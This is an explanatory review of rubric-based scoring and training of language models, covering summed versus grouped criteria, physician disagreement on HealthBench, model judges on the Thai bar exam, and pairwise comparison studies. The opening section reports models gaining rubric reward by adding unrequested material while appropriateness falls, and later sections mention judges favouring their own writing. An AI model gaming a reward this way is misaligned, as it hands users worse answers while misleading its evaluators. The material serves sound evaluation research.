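None of them brought appropriateness back to 54.1. The groups are still added together, so a model can make up for failing one group by completing another, and it can still gain reward by adding extra material. In a repeat of the training, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8. With the rewritten groups, it was still 50.3 at step 50 but ended at 35.3.

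### Science, dialogue and writing

The researchers repeated the training in three other subjects. They compared the subjects by having DeepSeek-V4-Pro score 200 answers in each on four general criteria, such as whether the answer deals with the main request first and leaves out unhelpful material. The table shows how this score changed with training and how often two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum.

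| Subject | Change, weighted sum | Change, rewritten groups | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers untrained | GPT-5.6 Luna prefers untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0% | 1% |

The two judges disagree almost completely about the trained model's science answers, which were more complete and less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro evidently gave the completeness more weight than the length, while GPT-5.6 Luna didn't. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts also depended on the question it was asked. It preferred the trained model's science answers as wholes, but at least 99% of the ones it preferred failed its own criterion against redundancy. Both judges leaned towards the trained model in dialogue and preferred it almost unanimously in writing.

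The researchers trace part of this to what each subject's rubrics reward. Naming an item without analysing it earned 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue, 1.3 in writing and nothing in science, where the criteria require things like a derivation. Adding correct, unrequested material, however, earned between 10.8 and 22.7 points in every subject, including 18.9 in writing, where training improved the answers. The researchers say they can't yet explain that. The science rubrics are also shorter, averaging 7.5 criteria, some with negative weights, while the others have about 30 positive ones.

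A weighted sum suits some tasks. On ResearchQA, where a good answer covers as much of the literature as possible, the 4B model trained on the weighted sum scored 62.9, compared with 61.1 for the one trained on rewritten groups.

### Missing criteria or a faulty sum?

Mahmoud and colleagues suggested that the reversal comes from rubrics that omit important faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the sum, since the researchers could reduce the damage without changing any criterion. Its own results support both explanations. The researchers added one general criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address what the person asked, stay in scope and suit that person. Under the ordinary weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping the original criteria did. Combining the new criterion with the rewritten groups gave 43.1.

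The researchers don't count this criterion as part of their method because it requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, which makes the test easier. It was also hard to grade. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the untrained model's answers that the training judge had failed on this criterion, and judged 52% of the failures unwarranted. Even so, the one missing criterion mattered about as much as how the scores were combined. The failure clauses also make the comparison less clear, because a clause against needless tests adds a new requirement to the rubric. The two versions that kept the original wording give the fairest evidence against summing, and they recovered less than half of the loss.

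In science, keeping the criteria and changing only how the judge combined them recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for the rewritten groups. Wording seems to matter more there.

No way of combining scores can detect an omission that the rubric doesn't cover. Without the first line of the fever rubric, the answer that leaves out the emergency advice would score 1.00 whether the criteria were summed, grouped or combined by any other rule. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a test of rubric scores on medical errors, concludes that in high-stakes uses automated scores should supplement review by clinicians, not replace it.

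### Credit that depends on another criterion

Sometimes one criterion deserves credit only if another holds. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term "false credit propagation" for scoring that ignores this dependence. In one of their examples, a patient with leg cramps has a normal potassium level of 3.9. One criterion asks the answer to explain that the level is normal, and another asks it to conclude that low potassium is unlikely to be the cause. Under a sum, an answer that misreads the result but still reaches the conclusion would earn the points for the second criterion, although its conclusion has no support. Penalties can go wrong in the same way. For example, a penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy should count only if the patient is pregnant.

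Lv and colleagues have a language model mark these links in each rubric before training. The judge gives every criterion a score between 0 and 1, and software then lowers the score of a dependent criterion if its prerequisite fails:

adjusted score = score × (prerequisite + (1 − prerequisite) × λ)

λ is the share of credit a criterion keeps when its prerequisite fails completely. It is 0.6 for a weak link, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 when the prerequisite decides whether the criterion applies. If the judge scores the potassium conclusion 0.9 and the explanation behind it 0.1, then with a strong link the conclusion counts for 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25.

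They trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them on medical, writing and legal benchmarks. The average score was 66.5 with a plain sum and 73.3 with the adjustment. A strict version that cancelled all credit when the prerequisite failed scored about 64, worse than the plain sum, because judges make mistakes and one wrong verdict cancels credit the answer has earned. On cases that people had labelled, the strict version kept 23% of the credit that met its prerequisite, compared with 65% for the softer one.

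Lv and colleagues also tried the plain sum with each prerequisite written into the wording of the dependent criterion. This scored 70.2, so clearer criteria alone produced a little over half of the gain. The wording and the arithmetic both seem to matter here too.

The experiment's weakness is that its final scores come from the benchmarks' own rubrics. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, scores of this kind rose while appropriateness fell. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred the adjusted version in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties, but Lv and colleagues say this measures how well the answers seemed to fit the rubric, not whether an expert would call them correct.

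### Keeping the decisive criterion out of the sum

The simplest way to stop compensation is to let one failure decide the score. *GAPS* sets a clinical answer's score to zero if it contains any critical error. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a similar rule in training. It labels some criteria essential and gives zero reward to an answer that fails one of them or only partly meets two. If the emergency advice were marked as essential, the first answer to the parent would still score 0.50 and the second would score zero.

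This works only if the rule applies to the final score. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) limited each step of a model's reasoning to the lower of its scores for logic and factual accuracy, then averaged the steps into a single reward. The limit had no effect on the results, because good steps could still outweigh a failed one in the average.

An evaluator can also report the failure separately. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) asks the author of each medical case to write down, before seeing any answers, which actions and omissions would be dangerous and how much delay would matter. An assessor flags an answer that makes one of these errors and reports the flag next to the score, so a high total can't hide it. The flag covers only dangers the case author foresaw, so, as the proposal acknowledges, an unflagged answer isn't necessarily safe.

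*A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) also records critical failures separately, and its results show that giving a criterion slightly more weight instead can have little effect on the total. Medical safety has 1.25 times the weight of most other modules. When the researchers weighted every module equally, an answer's total changed by an average of 0.009 on a scale of 0 to 2.

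A separate flag is harder to use in training, because GRPO needs one number for each answer. A developer could give flagged answers a score of zero, but then one wrong verdict from the judge would erase the credit for everything the answer did well. If every answer in a group got a zero, the model would learn nothing from that question.

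## How much can a rubric score mean when experts disagree?

Groups, prerequisites and automatic zeros all assume that each verdict on a criterion is right or wrong, but in open-ended work experts often give different verdicts on the same answer. Suppose a rubric for the message "My baby has a fever" requires a clear referral to emergency care, and a reply mentions emergency care in its third sentence. One physician marks the criterion met and another marks it not met. A model judge has to choose one mark, so it will contradict one of the physicians.

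### The agreement ceiling

Splits like this limit how closely any judge can agree with experts. In the HealthBench marks that OpenAI released, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one reply. Assume that two physicians marked every case. A perfect judge matches both of them on the 77.5% of cases where they agree. On the rest, any verdict matches exactly one of the two, which counts as half. The highest possible average agreement is therefore

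77.5% + 22.5% ÷ 2 = 88.75%

Two physicians agree only 77.5% of the time, so a judge that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with one another can still improve. The same is true of macro F1. If we pool all the physicians' marks, 77% of which were "met", a second physician would score about 0.68 and the best possible judge about 0.86. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, much closer to the second physician. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that disagreement among physicians explains this score more than the model's weakness does. By this rough calculation, though, disagreement explains only about half of the gap between 0.709 and a perfect score of 1.

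The true ceiling is probably below 88.75%, because two physicians sometimes agree where a third would dissent. At one extreme, physicians might be evenly divided on 45% of cases and unanimous on the other 55%. Two random physicians would then split on half of the divided cases, which gives the same 22.5% disagreement rate, but no judge could match a new physician more than 55% + 45% ÷ 2 = 77.5% of the time. At the other extreme, if about 13% of physicians dissented on every case, the ceiling would be about 87%. The data can't show which is closer to the truth, because 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders.

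### What physicians disagree about

In February 2026, Borgohain and Mariathas used the 60,896 marks to look for the source of the disagreement. They coded each mark as 1 or 0 and split the variance into a part due to who gave the mark, a part due to the criterion, and the rest.

| Source of variance in the marks | Share |
|---|---|
| The physician | 2.4% |
| The criterion | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

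The small share for physicians means few of them were generally strict or lenient. The criterion matters more because replies meet some criteria more often than others, but it explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. Rewriting criteria would therefore probably remove little disagreement. This fits Han and Kim's experiment, in which clearer clauses made model judges agree more with one another but not detectably more with experts.

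The 81.8% overstates the share due to disagreement. The statistical model has no term for the case, so the remainder also includes variation from some replies meeting a criterion and others not. The disagreement rate can be used to separate the two roughly. Two marks that differ on 22.5% of cases imply a variance of 0.225 ÷ 2 = 0.1125 between graders of the same case, out of a total of 0.181. Subtracting the variance due to differences in physicians' general strictness leaves about 0.108, or 60% of the total. The other 22 points or so of the 81.8% come from real differences between cases.

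Borgohain and Mariathas found little that predicted where physicians would disagree. No two medical specialties differed reliably, and neither reply length nor criterion length made a clear difference. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad replies and disagreed on borderline ones, but part of that pattern is automatic because the researchers measured quality with the same marks they used to measure agreement.

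Missing information had the clearest effect on disagreement. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty, so the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high. When medical knowledge itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4% of cases, which was not measurably different from the rate with no uncertainty.

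This second result is surprising but has a plausible explanation. Physicians who agree that the evidence is unclear can also agree that a reply should say so. But if a parent doesn't give the baby's age, physicians have to guess it, and one may grade the reply for a newborn while another grades it for a toddler.

Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that evaluators could reduce disagreement by filling such gaps in the test conversations. But patients often leave out what a doctor needs to know, and a good reply asks for it. Conversations that test whether a model asks for missing context had the highest disagreement rate of HealthBench's seven themes, at 30.0%. Filling in that context would remove some of the harder and more realistic tasks, introducing gradability bias into the choice of tasks. The reduction in disagreement would also be modest, since the uncertainty labels explained only about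 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### Noise or a defensible difference?

Disagreement can be noise, meaning random error that an average over enough graders would remove. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of methods for grading written legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of one professor's grades was 0.58, and that of the average of all 17 was 0.96. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k graders gives the same result:

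reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.58 and k = 17 professors, the Spearman–Brown formula gives their average score a reliability of 9.86 ÷ 10.28 = 0.96. With two professors it would be 0.73, and with three 0.81. If disagreement is noise, an evaluator needs more graders, and their average is the best available standard.

Averaging over many tasks also hides noise in individual scores, so a benchmark with thousands of conversations can rank models consistently even if many of those scores are unreliable. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, a 2026 study of 105,600 evaluations by three model judges, found that the judges ranked 32 models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.99), although their scores for single answers correlated at only 0.72.

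Experts can also disagree because they apply different defensible standards. Nagl points out that under German examination law, examiners must not mark a student's solution as wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued, even if they prefer another one, though they may give it fewer points for weak arguments. Nothing similar protects a grader who holds a minority view of what an answer is worth, and averaging the scores hides that view.

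Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) tested what model judges do in this situation using the Thai bar examination. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, three qualified examiners and 26 model judges graded the same 15 essay answers from 0 to 10. All the graders had the question, the official answer and the official grading regulation. Under the regulation, the grade depends on both whether the conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is. A correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 point with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 with good reasoning.

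In three of the answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion about a company's liability without citing the section of the code that decides the question. The regulation has no rule for this omission. Examiner A treated it as fatal, while B and C thought the candidate had explained the substance well enough.

| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
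|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First disputed answer | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second disputed answer | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third disputed answer | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Average of the other 12 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 6.3 |

Examiner A was only slightly stricter than the others on the remaining 12 answers, so general severity can't explain a gap of five or six points. All three model judges in the table identified the missing citation in all three answers, so they disagreed with A only about how much it mattered.

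Of the 26 model judges, 22 gave the disputed answers an average score of 5 or more, in or near the range that B and C used. Three averaged between 4.5 and 4.8. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to A, with an average of 2.3, though it gave one of the three answers 5.5. Judges from every company and price level in the test agreed with the majority, so a more capable judge wouldn't solve the problem.

The three model judges in the table agreed with one another much more than the examiners did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 against 0.36. Without the three disputed answers, the figures were 0.79 and 0.73. The models' apparent advantage in consistency therefore came almost entirely from those three answers, on which they all took a similar side.

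Developers usually choose the judge that agrees best with a panel of experts. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that this method would reject a judge that graded like A, because the panel's average is closer to B and C. The average for the first disputed answer is 5.3, which falls in the range for "acceptable" reasoning, a category no examiner chose. The chosen judge would look reliable while applying one reading of the regulation, and people who saw only its scores would not know that another reading existed.

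The evidence is thin, consisting of three answers to one question and one dissenting examiner. The researchers also counted a judge as agreeing with the majority if its average was within a point of the majority's range. But 18 of the 26 judges averaged 6 or more, so the pattern doesn't depend on that allowance. We can't run the same test on HealthBench because nearly all its splits are one physician against one, so there is no majority.

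A rubric can leave a result open even if every criterion is clear. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) considers rubrics that list criteria such as safety and concision but have no rule for conflicts between them. If one answer is safer and the other is shorter, the winner depends on how the criteria are weighted, which the rubric doesn't specify. Even a judge that picks the same winner as a person has then chosen its own weighting. The paper recommends checking whether the rubric settles a comparison before measuring the judge's agreement with people.

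### Keeping only the criteria that experts accept

Benchmark designers often deal with disagreement by discarding whatever causes it. HealthBench Consensus contains 3,671 conversations and the 34 criteria that several physicians had validated, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks. Such filtering could leave only safe and obvious criteria, as happened with the examination checklists Chumley described.

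The 34 criteria don't fit that description well, because they cover emergency referrals, uncertainty and how much detail a reader needs, all of which require judgment. Borgohain and Mariathas had three models sort the criteria, and most were classed as normative, though the sorting was only moderately consistent. Meeting a normative criterion depends on how good something is, rather than whether a fact is present. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the damage from rubric-based training showed up on these 34 criteria but not on the ones written for each conversation.

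The physicians had agreed that these 34 criteria were worth applying, but the 22.5% disagreement rate on the same criteria shows that physicians still often differ on whether a reply meets them. Choosing criteria by consensus probably does remove those on which medical opinion is divided, such as how firmly a reply should discourage a scan that a worried patient wants.

Filtering by the consistency of marks removes more criteria. *FinResearchBench II* began with 14,450 candidate criteria, about 139 for each question on financial research. It kept only those that three model judges marked consistently, about 35 per question. A second filter removed criteria that didn't distinguish between products, mostly ones that every report met, and left 25. It widened the gap between the best and worst pass rates from 25.6 to 36.4 percentage points without changing the products' ranking.

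The stable order shows that the second filter did no harm, but it doesn't test the first one, which discarded about three quarters of the candidates. The benchmark's comparison with analysts showed that such a filter can discard criteria that experts mark consistently. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, the three judges were least consistent on the best answers, so a filter for consistency may also remove the criteria that separate excellent work from good work.

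Contested questions and difficult questions aren't always the same. *PADMÉ* (2026), a method for testing judges of AI agents, used model judges to filter pairs of answers that three people had compared. The filter removed pairs on which the people were split, so agreement rose. Their average confidence barely changed, from 1.49 to 1.51 on a scale of 0 to 2, so the remaining pairs were still about as hard to judge. An older study of language tests, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), found that the examples models got right easily tended to be the ones on which human annotators agreed. Filtering for agreement may therefore make a test easier or leave it about as hard. Either way, it removes contested questions, so the score can't show how a model handles questions that divide experts.

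### Is expert opinion the right standard?

Evidence-based medicine ranks expert opinion well below clinical trials and systematic reviews. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue that HealthBench relies too heavily on such opinion and risks turning regional habits and the quirks of individual doctors into a standard. They are particularly concerned about Africa, where HealthBench's coverage of neglected tropical diseases is sparse and its criteria may contradict local guidelines. They propose linking each criterion to a clinical guideline, giving more weight to criteria with stronger evidence, and allowing exceptions where the local context requires them.

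The *GAPS* benchmark, published in October 2025, used software to generate 92 questions about lung cancer and 1,691 criteria from an American guideline and related evidence. *GAPS* reports 90% agreement with clinicians, with a kappa of 0.77. Both figures are higher than HealthBench's, as we would expect when criteria restate published recommendations, but the two benchmarks measured agreement on different material.

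However, this approach needs guidelines to settle more questions than they do. Only 7 of the 92 questions in *GAPS* concern cases where evidence is sparse or conflicting, and the software excluded cases that the evidence didn't support at all. On those 7 questions, GPT-5 scored 0.45, compared with 0.72 on factual recall, and every other model scored below 0.35. The models were weakest where guidelines help least, and a benchmark built from guidelines will contain few such questions. This is still gradability bias, because the benchmark favors questions that published evidence can settle, just as earlier benchmarks favored questions with an answer key.

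Individual physicians' quirks may also matter less than Mutisya and colleagues fear. In HealthBench, which physician did the marking explained 2.4% of the variance. But that figure reflects only how strict each physician generally was in applying 34 agreed criteria. It doesn't show whether physicians' own training shaped the thousands of criteria written for single conversations, or whether physicians from one region would reject criteria written in another. The objection about regional bias stands until someone compares the marks by country, though an American guideline wouldn't remove that bias either.

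Expert judgment is also needed on questions that guidelines barely cover, such as how much detail to give a frightened parent. An expert would have to decide when to apply the exceptions for local context that Mutisya and colleagues want. A sensible rubric would use both standards and label each criterion as based on a guideline or on the opinion of several experts.

### Reporting uncertainty in the score

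Most rubric scores are a single number that doesn't show how doubtful the underlying verdicts were. *Autorubric* can have several judges vote on each criterion, which Rao and Callison-Burch recommend for reducing random variation and the biases of any one model. The Thai examination shows the weakness of voting, since nearly all the judges there would have voted the same way.

*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* gives each verdict a weight that depends on how steady it is. The judge marks a criterion six times, each time with a differently worded prompt that means the same thing. If five of the six answers are "yes", the verdict is "yes" and its distance from unanimity is 1 ÷ 6, or about 0.17. The method compares this distance with the judge's record on about 2,000 criteria whose correct marks are known:

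weight = (1 + number of known criteria with a distance at least as large) ÷ (number of known criteria + 1)

For each known criterion, the distance is the difference between the share of "yes" answers and the correct mark, so confident errors produce large distances. If 300 of 1,999 known criteria had a distance of 0.17 or more, the new verdict would get a weight of 301 ÷ 2,000, or about 0.15. A unanimous verdict gets a weight of 1. The software then rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

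The researchers report that this made judges more accurate at choosing the answer people preferred. A simpler alternative, repeating the same prompt with some randomness and weighting by the votes, had mixed results. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, it raised accuracy from 62.5% to 73.1% on a set of precise instructions but lowered it from 72.9% to 71.1% on another benchmark.

These weights measure whether a judge is consistent with itself, not whether experts would agree. In the Thai experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers three more times and gave almost exactly the same scores, including on the answers where the examiners were six points apart. A method based only on consistency would treat those scores as certain.

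A judge can also decline to give a verdict. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses answers that people have marked to set an uncertainty threshold. It chooses the threshold so that, with high probability, the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives stays below a limit, such as 10%. When its uncertainty is above the threshold, the judge first searches the web for evidence. If it is still unsure, it gives no verdict and flags the answer for a person.

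The guarantee is useful for factual questions, but it assumes that every answer has one correct mark. If physicians disagree on a case, the person whose mark went into the calibration data defines what counts as an error. The researchers also didn't carry out the human review, so the flagged answers were left out of the evaluation. A benchmark that did the same would score models only on answers that are easy for a judge to mark.

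Borgohain and Mariathas recommend reporting results separately for cases where experts agree and cases where they don't. A developer could then see whether a model had made a clear mistake or had sided with one physician against another. A score can also be reported as a range. The reply to the patient with chest pain scored 0.45 in the original example. Suppose physicians disagree about whether its words were plain, worth 2 points, and whether it really recommended a drug dose, which costs 4. The total then lies between 9 and 15 points out of 20, a score from 0.45 to 0.75. If another model's reply scored 0.60 on criteria that nobody disputes, which reply ranked higher would depend on which physician was right.

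Evaluators could calculate benchmark scores twice, once with every disputed criterion decided in the model's favour and once against it, and report whether the ranking of models stays the same. This requires marks from at least two experts on each criterion. For HealthBench, OpenAI has released such marks only for the 34 consensus criteria, so nobody outside the company can tell which of the other criteria physicians would dispute.

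## Does comparing two answers capture what a rubric misses?

Two physicians may disagree about whether a reply uses plain words but still agree that it is better than another reply. Comparative judgment, also called pairwise comparison, relies on this. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they rate one alone. Education researchers have since used the method to mark essays.

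A judge comparing two answers can act on faults that no rubric lists, such as a mention of debts in a condolence letter, and can prefer the short reply about back pain because it is short. The judge may also notice that one answer omits advice if the other includes it, though the models in *AbsenceBench* overlooked removed lines even when they had the complete text.

Comparisons could also beat scores only because choosing between two answers is easier than scoring each one. They would then measure the same qualities more consistently, which is useful but would not reduce gradability bias. The bias shrinks only if judges consider qualities that the rubric omits.

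### Turning choices into a ranking

The standard method is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each answer a strength and assumes that

probability that A beats B = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

where a and b are the strengths of A and B. Software then finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose that readers compare three letters of condolence, each pair 15 times.

| Pair | Choices | Share won by the first letter |
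|---|---|---|
| A against B | 10 to 5 | 67% |
| A against C | 12 to 3 | 80% |
| B against C | 10 to 5 | 67% |

The values eᵃ = 4, eᵇ = 2 and eᶜ = 1 fit these results exactly, since 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67, 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80 and 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67. The ranking is therefore A, B, C. Real choices seldom fit exactly, so the software finds the closest fit.

The model also accounts for the strength of each letter's opponents. If a fourth letter, D, meets only C and wins 12 times out of 15, the model gives it the same strength as A, even though D won 80% of its comparisons and A won 73% (22 out of 30), because D faced only the weakest letter. Leaderboards often convert strengths to the Elo scale from chess, on which doubling eᵃ adds about 120 points.

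The model assumes that one scale explains every choice. If readers preferred A to B for its warmth, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its accuracy, each by 10 to 5, the model would give all three letters the same strength. The ranking would hide the disagreement, as an average of examiners' grades does.

### Is choosing simply easier?

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested comparisons where unlisted qualities could hardly matter. Models judged one named quality in each of three sets of political texts, such as how negative a campaign advertisement was. Choosing between two texts gave better measurements than rating each text from 1 to 9, because the models bunched their ratings on a few numbers. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave most of the advertisements a 1 or an 8.

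This advantage disappeared when Licht and colleagues averaged the possible ratings, weighting each number by the probability the model gave it. A model that split its probability about evenly between 6 and 8 would score a text near 7. These averages were as good as the pairwise results or better, so part of the benefit of comparing comes from avoiding models' poor use of number scales. Yes-or-no criteria also avoid some of this problem, so any advantage comparison has over them needs another explanation.

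### Attorneys' choices and attorneys' scores

Testing whether rubrics or comparisons are better at recognising good work requires knowing which answers are better, but any expert verdict would itself come from one of those methods. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by using answers written to differ in quality. They took 30 tasks, such as advising a client on the treatment of employee shares in a merger, from BigLaw Bench, a private collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels, with instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including completeness, judgment and nuance.

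The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. From task to task, each lawyer alternated between scoring three answers with an expert-written rubric and picking the better answer in each of the three possible pairs.

| | Comparing pairs | Scoring with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| How often the higher-level answer won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, all lawyers pooled | 0.91 | 0.15 |
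| Median time for one judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Pooling the lawyers' comparisons ranked the levels almost perfectly, although a single lawyer's choice was right only two times in three. About 17 lawyers judged each pair of levels on each task. If each is right 67% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. The near-perfect ranking therefore reflects many modestly accurate judgments combined, and doesn't show that each lawyer could reliably recognise the better memo. Pooling didn't fix the rubric scores, because averaging more scores doesn't help when the rubric itself barely separates the levels.

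Answers at two different levels earned the same points on a criterion about three quarters of the time. Yang and colleagues also sorted 84 criteria from five of the rubrics. Four fifths matched one of the six ways the answers were meant to differ, mostly completeness. This fits gradability bias in how criteria are written, but five rubrics are a small sample, and better rubrics might have done better.

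Length complicates the result more seriously. The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of their earlier pairs again, after the researchers had regenerated the weaker answer to exceed the excellent one by roughly as many words as it had previously fallen short. The excellent answer's win rate dropped from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, then

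contribution of length = (70.3 − 43.7) ÷ 2 = 13.3 points

With length balanced, the excellent answers would have won 57.0% of the time. That is slightly above the 54.2% with rubrics, although the two figures come from different sets of judgments and length may have raised the rubric scores too. The regenerated answers may also have contained more useful analysis, so the lawyers weren't necessarily wrong to prefer them.

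The results by years in practice give little support to the idea that comparisons draw out expertise. Lawyers with four to seven years in practice chose the higher-level answer 74% of the time, but those with at least 20 years did so only 56% of the time. Yang and colleagues think this fits the simpler explanation that choosing is easier than scoring. The most senior lawyers may instead have been less impressed by a longer memo, but the study included only seven of them, so it is hard to say.

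### Model judges on the same answers

The researchers gave the same answers to model judges. The table shows how often the higher-level answer won.

| Judge | Comparing pairs | Scoring with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

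A judge that always chose the longer answer would have scored 99.3%. So although Claude Opus 4.8 appears to be a far better judge than the lawyers, we can't tell from these figures how much the models responded to anything besides length.

Agreement with the lawyers is more informative. The correlation between GPT-5.4's ordering of the levels and the lawyers' ordering was 0.20 with rubrics and 0.38 with comparisons. For GPT-5.4 mini, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.61. The smaller model agreed more with the lawyers, but its choices were also the easiest to predict from surface features such as word count, sentence length and number of headings. It and the lawyers may have been responding to those same features.

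Deductions explain much of GPT-5.4's poor showing with rubrics. It gave more positive points at each higher level (9.4, 9.9, 10.3), but it also deducted more (1.9, 2.3, 3.0), so the totals hardly moved. Without the deductions, excellent answers outscored intermediate ones on 83% of the tasks instead of 37%. Longer answers may really contain more errors, as Mahmoud and colleagues found in rubric-trained models. But removing deductions changed the lawyers' results very little, so GPT-5.4 may have penalised faults that the lawyers didn't see or didn't think mattered.

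### Comparing with the rubric in hand

A result from American law schools suggests the opposite. Nagl reports that Cope and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 205 student scripts from four final exams. Its grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it used the professor's rubric and 0.66 to 0.80 when it didn't. Having GPT-5 compare scripts in pairs, with the rubric, brought no further improvement.

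This is weak evidence that comparisons fail to catch what rubrics miss. The judge still used the professor's rubric, and its results were checked against the professor's own grades. Noticing a quality that the professor neither listed nor rewarded could not have improved the match with those grades.

The two studies also used very different answers. Nagl points out that the answers in the attorneys' study were better or worse in every respect, whereas real answers differ in which issues they address, and a rubric records that difference. A rubric helps, for example, when a student misses one of five legal issues but writes beautifully about the other four. Yang and colleagues also tested answers with mixed strengths, and comparisons kept a similar advantage, but only model judges took part in that test.

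### Comparing AI work with professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used comparisons on a much larger scale. OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a price quotation for a hospital supplier's client or a report on an insurance claim. Each task came with a professional's finished work. For 220 tasks, other professionals compared that work with a model's without being told which was which, taking more than an hour per comparison on average.

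Claude Opus 4.1 did best among the models tested in 2025, matching or beating the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties). It also discusses the Remote Labor Index, in which experts judge whether an AI system's work is at least as good as a freelancer's on real projects, mostly in design and multimedia. The best score there was only 4%.

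OpenAI also trained a model, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons as the professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues measured its agreement with them by scoring a win for the AI work as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0:

agreement = 1 − |expert's score − grader's score|

The automatic grader agreed with professionals 65.7% of the time on average, and two professionals agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. A grader that called everything a tie would score at least 50% on this measure, so even the professionals were at most 21 points above a useless grader, and the five-point gap is a substantial part of that range. The automatic grader did worse on the work of OpenAI's strongest models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own writing. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's, so the grader is least reliable on strong models,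 where developers most want a verdict.

Others have automated the comparisons anyway. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA on the 220 public tasks because, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, paid experts are slow and expensive. In the version that Brand and Burnham describe, Gemini 3 Pro compared the work of two models, and the results were converted to Elo scores. The comparisons didn't include any professional's work, so the scores rank the models but don't show whether any of them would satisfy a client.

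### Order, style and tone

Comparisons have biases that separate scoring avoids. Lin notes that earlier researchers found that model judges are sensitive to the order of the two answers and tend to prefer their own answers. If a judge picks the first answer 60% of the time when the two are equally good, a model that always appears first would gain about 70 Elo points without giving better answers. Showing every pair in both orders and combining the verdicts, as Licht and colleagues did, corrects this order bias.

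The effect of style is harder to cancel. In GDPval, Claude did best on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 did best on accuracy. The Decoder (2025) observes that neat formatting and strong visuals could win comparisons even when the content was no better, and that this advantage disappeared in plain text. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its work, inspect the layout of its files and avoid padding, the professionals preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. Some of that gain was deserved, because more than half of its PDFs had previously contained stray black squares that a client would mind.

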